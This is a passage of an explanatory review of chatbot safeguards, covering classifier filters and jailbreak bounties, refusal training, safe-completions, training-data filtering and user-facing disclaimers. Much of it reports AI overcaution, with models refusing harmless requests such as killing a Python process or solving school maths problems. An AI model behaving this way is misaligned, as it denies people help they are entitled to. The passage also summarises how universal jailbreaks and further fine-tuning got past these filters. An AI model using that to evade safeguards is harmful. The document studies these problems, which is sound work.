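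Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score at that token and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The probe can then give the shared opening a low score with almost no penalty, even in the exchange that later becomes harmful, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word is less likely to trigger a flag.

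They had people attack four versions of the system, and counted an attack as "high-risk" if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons:

| Version | High-risk attacks found | Queries by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
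| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on only one success. If this version were only as good as the two-stage cascade, we would expect about 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and the chance of seeing one or none would be nearly even. The three newer versions together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. This is some evidence that reading replies in context helps, but we can't tell from it which of the newer versions is safest. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the target questions and payments changed between versions.

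The table also shows that most of the fall in wrongful refusals happened without the new design. Anthropic's headline comparison is between the final version's 0.05% flag rate and the 0.38% from 2025, but a more recent system with the older design refused just 0.073% of traffic. The final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, so its clearest advantage over them is that it needs less computing power.

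Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. We can't assume that the final version would withstand the same testing.

An attacker who gets past the filter may not get the model's full abilities. The researchers used two attack methods that worked on the older design to ask Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. Wrong answers are a serious problem for an attacker who lacks the expertise to check them. But the large difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as the researchers warn.

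### Guard models that anyone can download

A company that doesn't want to build its own filter can use an open *guard model*, a classifier whose weights are public. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes two such models, released in July 2026, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They check only the user's prompt, so they can't catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question.

The developers adopt Anthropic's idea of generating training data from written rules, but apply it much more broadly, to 29 harmful policy areas that range from weapons to fraud and copyright. To try to stop the classifier from relying on keywords, they also generate harmless prompts for every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating fires. These harmless prompts make up 48% of the training data, and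 the harmful prompts make up 35%.

This is a sensible response to the problem with the word "gay", because the same words appear in both the harmful and harmless prompts given to the classifier. The developers do the same for language, using harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages so that a prompt isn't suspicious just because it is in Tamil or Polish. But balancing languages doesn't automatically balance the dialects within them, so African-American English would need its own test.

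Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model misses an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger model flags 3.5% of harmless prompts. According to the developers, the smaller model scores better overall than any other open guard they tested, including models over 30 times its size. They also argue that most of the apparent misses are labeling errors in the benchmarks. That may be true, but developers who review their own model's mistakes have an incentive to find fault with the test.

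A false positive rate of 4.3% would be far too high for automatic blocking on a popular chatbot. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, about 98% of the flags would be wrong. The rate on real traffic could be lower, since benchmarks often include harmless prompts that look dangerous. Anthropic's 0.05% is still a risky guide to what filters in general can do, because nearly everything people talk about is irrelevant to a weapons filter, while a general guard covers many everyday subjects where harm is difficult to judge.

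### Independent tests and ordinary conversation

Developers ran nearly all these tests on their own systems. Anthropic's bounty hunters were outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions and used language models to grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the filter, but don't report those groups' results separately.

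SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, described in the first section, is more independent. But SecureBio tested the whole system, so its figures don't separate the effect of the filters from that of training.

Even a perfect result on weapons questions would be weak evidence that a safeguard prevents most of the harm chatbots do in ordinary conversation. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a filter can ruin the project by blocking help with some of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A filter that fails more often than not can therefore still be useful against weapons projects. But a single reply that encourages someone to kill themselves can be disastrous,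 so the same failure rate would be indefensible in a filter meant to block such replies.

Rules for ordinary conversation are also harder to write. People largely agree that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make nerve gas, but they agree much less about what is offensive, and a classifier can't be reliably right about cases where the people judging it disagree. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the raters' agreement on toxicity scored 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

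Blocking the reply is usually enough when someone asks for a weapon, but not when someone is in distress. Xu and colleagues explicitly excluded replies to talk of self-harm from their study, and changing the subject would be a terrible way to respond to it. A filter can block a harmful reply, but the company still has to provide a helpful one, either by training the model to write it or by preparing a message in advance.

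## Experiments on changing the model, and the cost in wrongful refusals

In the 2020 BlenderBot experiment, the chatbot was trained simply to change the subject. Developers now train chatbots to refuse or give partial answers, and some remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. All of these methods can make the chatbot less useful to people with harmless questions.

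### How refusal training works

In refusal training, a model that saw only harmful requests paired with refusals would learn to refuse everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers. Training then tries to minimise:

α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

The error is large when the model gives a low probability to the reply it is supposed to learn. If α is 1, the model learns only refusals, and lowering α puts more weight on ordinary answers.

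Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and only 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterwards, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest refused 75%. But refusals of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous also rose above 20%, and the two refusal rates increased together as training went on.

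In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model has no set reply to copy, and learns only from the scores of a *reward model*, the second model that predicts people's preferences. On its own, this would push the chatbot towards anything the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

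KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained model's replies. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the model writes more replies that it would rarely have written before.

The weight β sets the price of departing from the starting model. If training could adjust the probability of every reply freely, the best solution would be:

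new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially refuses each of two requests 10% of the time. One is harmful, and refusing it earns 1 more unit of reward than answering. The other is harmless, but a small error in the reward model gives refusing 0.2 more units than answering.

| Penalty weight β | Refusals of the harmful request | Refusals of the harmless request |
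|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 23% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 45% |

With a heavy penalty, the model still answers most harmful requests. Reducing the penalty nearly eliminates those answers but turns a small mistake in the reward into many wrongful refusals. Developers can avoid this trade-off only by improving the reward, because changing β just selects a different row of the table.

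The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats the two requests as separate. A real model uses the same weights for every request, so training it to refuse one can make it refuse another, even if the reward model scored that one correctly.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

A request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product while posing as genuine customers, is harmful only because of the deception. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all fine, but refusal training teaches the model to associate refusal with every part of the request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmless parts *refusal triggers*.

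To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They then had GPT-4o reword each harmless version three times, each time allowing it to stray further from the original, and measured how often a model refused them.

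Before refusal training, the model refused under 4% of these harmless requests. After training with α set to 0.2, it refused 71% of the versions closest to the harmful originals and 45% of the most distant ones. With α set to 1, it refused nearly everything, but we can learn little from that result because the training included no ordinary answers.

Lu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of the same effect. When a model learns to refuse request A, the change in its chance of refusing request B is roughly proportional to a similarity score, K(A, B). This score is high when weight changes that alter the response to A also alter the response to B. Throughout training, harmful prompts had high similarity scores with harmless prompts that sounded like them. Ordinary refusal training left these scores about the same, so it could not stop refusals from spreading to the harmless prompts.

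The obvious remedy is to add harmless examples, but they have to resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca with just 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. They used each set as the harmless half of the training data for a Llama 3 model whose safety training someone had already removed:

| Test | Before refusal training | Trained with general examples | Trained with matched examples |
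|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Everyday questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Difficult harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched examples clearly did better than the general ones, despite being far fewer. But the paper's claim that they bring refusals below the starting level is wrong for this experiment, where refusals rose on every test of harmless requests. The matched examples also led the model to refuse fewer harmful requests. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the model failed to refuse 25.3% of harmful requests with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with general ones.

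The middle column is also a weak baseline, since a chatbot that refuses 96% of school maths problems is too broken to release. Lu and colleagues used a similar mix of Alpaca instructions and refusals, and report that their models kept their general abilities. The matched examples may therefore be making up for an unusually bad training set-up. The scoring is crude as well. It searches for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so it counts a useless reply without such a phrase as a successful attack.

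Lu and colleagues first train the model to separate its internal activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless prompts that sound similar, and only then teach it to refuse. They report fewer wrongful refusals with little loss of safety. However, the harmless prompts they use for the separation are the 250 from XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal that is also one of their benchmarks, so their results on the other benchmarks are more trustworthy.

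### Rewarding a safe answer

Refusal training relies on the model to judge each request, but people can disguise their requests. OpenAI researchers gave o3, one of the company's 2025 models, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model refused the one that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

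Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe OpenAI's alternative, which judges the reply instead. They first fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and multiplies the two:

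reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe reply. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a refusal with useful alternatives scores 1 and 0.5. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the model learns to offer the alternatives. A complete but dangerous answer might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0. If OpenAI added the scores instead, that answer's reward would be 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

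Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing someone to a safer way of reaching their goal. OpenAI also rewrote its rules on wrongdoing to fit the new method. Whether the model may answer now depends on whether the reply would meaningfully help someone do harm, so it may describe common car theft methods in broad terms. If the user states a harmful intention, the model should still refuse, even to give information that would otherwise be allowed.

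The researchers ran two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a small reasoning model that were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the new method. They tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the replies.

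In the controlled comparison, the new method made replies to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of the safe replies rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. The small gains are a bit disappointing, because wrongful refusals hurt people with legitimate questions. The large gain on malicious requests probably reflects the grading scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply offering safety advice scores 2.

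The human ratings are more persuasive. Outside reviewers compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without knowing which model wrote which reply or seeing OpenAI's rules. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other reply more helpful in 30%. The new method also produced a third fewer replies with the lowest safety rating.

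The remaining failures seem milder too. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderate or high in harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

OpenAI tested its own models and didn't test whether the behaviour lasts through further training. Its method also changes which requests the model refuses, which a company may not want. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach that leaves those decisions unchanged and is meant to make refusals more useful by including explanations and alternatives.

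### Removing the knowledge before training

A model trained to refuse requests still contains the knowledge needed to answer them, and anyone with the weights can often recover it with a little more training. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder filter used the blocklist only to flag documents, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. Building and running the most compute-intensive filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

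The researchers measured the result with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing gets 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model couldn't compare the options, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. The filtered model's 24.4% is about what random guessing would give, so the filter seems to have removed most of the knowledge that this test measures.

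Filtering was also unusually durable. Safeguards added after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text.

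O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They suspect that an attacker would have more trouble getting good training material, since the dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. But this protects the model only if such material is hard to find.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on the questions when they were given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by offering everyone the filtered model and giving only vetted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, which would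 combine data filtering with an audience limit.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because it taught them enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data instead of whole documents. A document about water-efficient farming might contain one sentence about *E. coli*, and removing the whole document wastes the rest. With their method, the model either sees the filtered tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have many dangerous abilities.

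With the tokens replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the factor was only about 30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, although the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards. In a test of durability, recovering the lost ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token replacement as after a well-known unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

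Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop the model from answering questions about it. One filtered model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. False answers may be tolerable, even desirable, when a user asks how to make a weapon, but they would be dangerous for a patient. The model therefore still needs training to refuse questions on the missing subject, and the type of filtering affects how well that training works. After the researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with replaced tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

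Rathi and Radford think that the model with replaced tokens learns a simple rule: refuse when a prompt contains words it never learned to predict. That would explain why the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A company that filtered out all of virology in this way might find it hard to train the model to answer a student's question but refuse a dangerous one.

These methods are suited to preventing harms that depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic text has not produced similarly durable results, and suggest this is because abuse requires no specialist knowledge. If they are right, no data filter will stop a chatbot from flattering a delusional user or encouraging someone's despair.

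### Wrongful refusals across 21 models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models to see whether those that refuse many harmless requests are at least safe. One of its benchmarks was XSTest, which combines 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones in similar language. A typical harmless prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Llama 2 refused, replying that it couldn't help anyone harm a living being, including a Python process.

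The main comparison used OR-Bench, which contains about 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 655 harmful requests. Another language model judged each reply.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

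Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two failures was −0.032, practically zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how often it gives harmful answers. The table shows that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety, since Airavata does badly on both measures. A model can also do well on both, since Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3-8B in each column.

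But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refuses more than three times as many harmless requests as any other. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published rates, the correlation among the other 21 models is about −0.4 (the paper gives the total as 21, but its results list 22). With so few models, that could still be chance, but the near-zero correlation is no longer good evidence that the two failures are unrelated.

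A company also can't predict from a comparison between models what will happen if it trains its own model to refuse more. Lu and colleagues followed individual models through training and found that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Both findings can be true, because better training methods can reduce both failures, which is why some models beat others on both. Training a model to refuse more with the same method means it answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones.

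The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but fewer than 3% of those in XSTest. The audited models are also mostly small and old. In OpenAI's more recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, covered in the first section, the over-refusal rate was 2.2% on biology prompts, but this isn't comparable with any rate in the table because the prompts are different.

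The audit also examined prompts that mention particular groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall in this test, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Training seems to have given these models the same problem that older toxicity filters had with the word "gay".

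In Al Hasan and Biswas's figures, the least protected group varies from model to model. The figures therefore don't support their further claim that models consistently protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, well above its rate for any other group. But DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for that group, at 0.05%, and its highest for prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%.

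They checked the grading with a second judge from a different developer. The two judges' over-refusal rates for the models had a correlation of 0.990, so the left-hand column of the table is fairly reliable. For harmful answers the correlation was only 0.356. One judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, and the other 1.12%. The judges mostly disagreed about replies that gave partial help or added a warning, the kind of replies that safe-completion training encourages.

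One of the researchers also read 50 cases in which the judges supposedly disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts should total no more than 50, because nobody can agree with both judges on a case they labelled differently. Either some of the cases weren't disagreements or the counts are wrong, so this check isn't a reason to trust the harmful-answer figures.

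### Effects on ability, variety and calibration

Safety training could also damage the model in ways unrelated to refusals. The measured damage from data filtering is small. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strictly filtered one 43.2%, and one with a milder filter in the final stage of training 44.8%. Averaged over four general tests, the strictly filtered model scored half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered one, and the mildly filtered model scored slightly higher. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology, the subject closest to the one they removed, and none in more distant subjects.

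All these models are weak, though, and a loss that does not show up in a model scoring 45% could appear in one that does advanced research. Losing knowledge close to the restricted topics is also the most worrying loss, because the people who need that knowledge are often doctors and biologists.

After refusal training, a model's unwillingness to answer is easily mistaken for lost ability. The model that refused 96% of school maths problems may still have been able to solve them, since it refused only 1% when Xue and colleagues trained it with better-matched harmless examples. The user gets no answer in either case, but a developer can fix unwillingness with better examples, whereas missing knowledge has to be taught again.

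The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests how training could reduce variety. Suppose a model gives one kind of answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and the reward model scores the first kind 1 unit higher. With β at 0.5, the best solution gives the first kind about 95% of the time. If both kinds were good, such as two styles of poem, a fairly mild preference would make users see much less of one.

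The same shift can spoil *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If the two answers are competing factual claims and the first is correct 70% of the time, the original model's probabilities were accurate. After training, the model gives 95% to a claim that is still right only 70% of the time. This happens whenever the reward reflects what people like to read more than what is true. Raising β reduces both effects but also weakens the safety training, as the first table showed. The size of the effects in a real chatbot depends on the reward model and on how close training gets to the ideal solution, so we can't work it out from this arithmetic alone.

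## Trials of disclaimers and warnings with users

Even a well-trained chatbot will sometimes sound surer than it should, and a cheap response is to warn the user. Whether a warning works depends on what it is for, and chatbots' notices have at least four different aims:

| Notice | What the user should believe | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | Software wrote the words | Be harder to persuade and less likely to get attached |
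| "This may be wrong" | Any particular answer could be false | Check before acting on it |
| "This is not professional advice" | No doctor or lawyer has vetted the answer | Consult one |
| "Time for a break?" | The conversation has gone on for a long time | Stop for a while |

A notice about one problem may not prevent another. A post on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog discusses whether telling people that ChatGPT can make mistakes is enough to stop them from treating it like a person. It probably isn't, since people make mistakes too.

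### Trusting less and judging better

A "this may be wrong" notice should make people reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones, but it could easily make them reject more of both. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If a warning makes users reject an extra 20% of its answers at random, they avoid 20 wrong answers and lose 180 right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found the same tradeoff among people searching for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better on questions it got right and worse on questions it got wrong.

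A fixed notice also looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't show which answers to doubt. It can improve people's judgement only by getting them to think harder or check elsewhere.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested warnings that gave no clue about which answers were wrong. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

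| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by about 9 points, nearly all of it on questions the AI got wrong, so they improved people's judgement as well as lowering their trust. Much of the gain probably came from checking, because people in this group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The overall gain from impersonal hedges was small enough to be due to chance.

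The comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within a group is less encouraging. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised users' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, but when it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. On these figures, hedging answers at random does more good than harm only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is about 70%. These breakdowns were exploratory, so the exact thresholds aren't reliable. But the accuracy of a chatbot that people find useful probably exceeds both, so it would need to hedge mainly its doubtful answers, which requires a well-calibrated model.

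The wording of a hedge also strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but chance can't explain a spread that wide.

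Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested something closer to the fixed notice on a real chatbot. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and then answered again. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information. A second group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and a third got the reasoning without the final answer. The results below cover cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

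| Version of the advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people follow less advice of both kinds, so most of its effect looks like a general loss of trust. The disclaimer seems to have improved their judgement, since the ratio of the first column to the second rose from 1.17 to 1.62. The p-value was 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

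But Bo and colleagues tested that ratio twelve times, across three versions of the advice and several ways of scoring two tasks, and this was the only result below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it could easily be luck. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio on the second task, which was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and it didn't significantly improve people's final answers on either task. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them more careful than someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

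A warning can fail even if people believe it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes beginners making charts with ChatGPT. Several said that it makes mistakes, but they still rarely checked its work. A warning would tell them nothing new, and an easy way to check might help them more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people can trust a chatbot and still check it routinely. If so, designers could encourage checking without making the chatbot seem unreliable.

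### AI labels and persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans that tested whether people discount an argument if they know that a machine wrote it. Each participant rated their support for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. They then read a message in favour of it, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the third who wrote it.

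The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 2 of the 10 points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference.

The test has some limits. The label called the AI an expert, which may have made it sound more credible. Of the people who saw no label, 31% already thought an AI had written the message. The researchers also chose policies that few people have firm views on. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

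Other experiments have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. People can think less of an argument because an AI wrote it and still change their minds just as much. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change of mind directly, which is the better test of whether a label protects people.

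### Medical disclaimers written by the model

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models' replies to medical questions included a disclaimer that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 they sent 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released since 2022. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of replies from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

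The rate did decline, but less smoothly than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and among the 2024 models the rate was 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. By 2025, though, none of the four models tested exceeded 2.1%.

For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure doesn't match the paper's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the published rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

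The audit also defines a disclaimer narrowly. A reply that told the patient to see a doctor but didn't mention the model's limits counted as having none. Disclaimers are meant to get people to see a doctor, so replies could have become more useful to patients while scoring worse. The researchers also used the models through developer APIs, so they wouldn't have seen any warning in the chat window.

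Because a model's own disclaimers are trained behaviour, more training can remove them. For mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. The change may have been deliberate, since OpenAI now counts excessive caveats as a fault, but training can also remove disclaimers without anyone intending it. For example, if a reward model scored replies 1 unit higher when they had no disclaimer, then by the previous section's formula with β at 0.5, a model that included one 26% of the time would do so only about 5% of the time after training.

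A notice in the interface stays until somebody edits it out, even if the model is retrained. But the same notice appears under a question about a rash and a question about chest pain, while a model can fit its warning to the case. Sharma and colleagues want every medical reply to carry a disclaimer adapted to how serious the situation is. That may be sensible, but they measured whether disclaimers appeared, not whether they changed what patients did.

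### Reminding attached users that a chatbot is not human

New York and California have passed laws requiring some chatbots to remind users that they are not human. In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may be useless or harmful for the people they are meant to protect.

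UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders tell people in relationships with chatbots nothing new, because they already know they are talking to software and get attached anyway. A reminder might even strengthen the attachment, since people confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could encourage someone to think about dying in order to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, also reports their concern that reminders may prompt people to disclose intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

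The claim that attached users already know they are talking to a chatbot seems the strongest. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing this makes people confide more. College students in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) described ChatGPT as a safe, low-risk place to talk about their feelings, which fits the idea. But Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people shared more, and felt better supported, when they thought the chatbot was a person. This is only indirect evidence about reminders, because the experiment changed what people believed, while a reminder repeats what attached users already believe.

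There is some evidence that knowing they are talking to an AI can hurt users. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, felt "really sad" to be venting to an AI because it seemed there was no one else. A reminder might well make that sadness worse, but the remark doesn't show how often or by how much. The argument about suicide rests on even less evidence, because one person's last message can't show how reminders affect other people.

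The best argument for reminders is also indirect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships after 21 days, but people who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder that made a chatbot seem less human might reduce those effects. But the finding is a correlation, the effects weren't necessarily bad, and someone can know that a companion is software while still experiencing it as a person.

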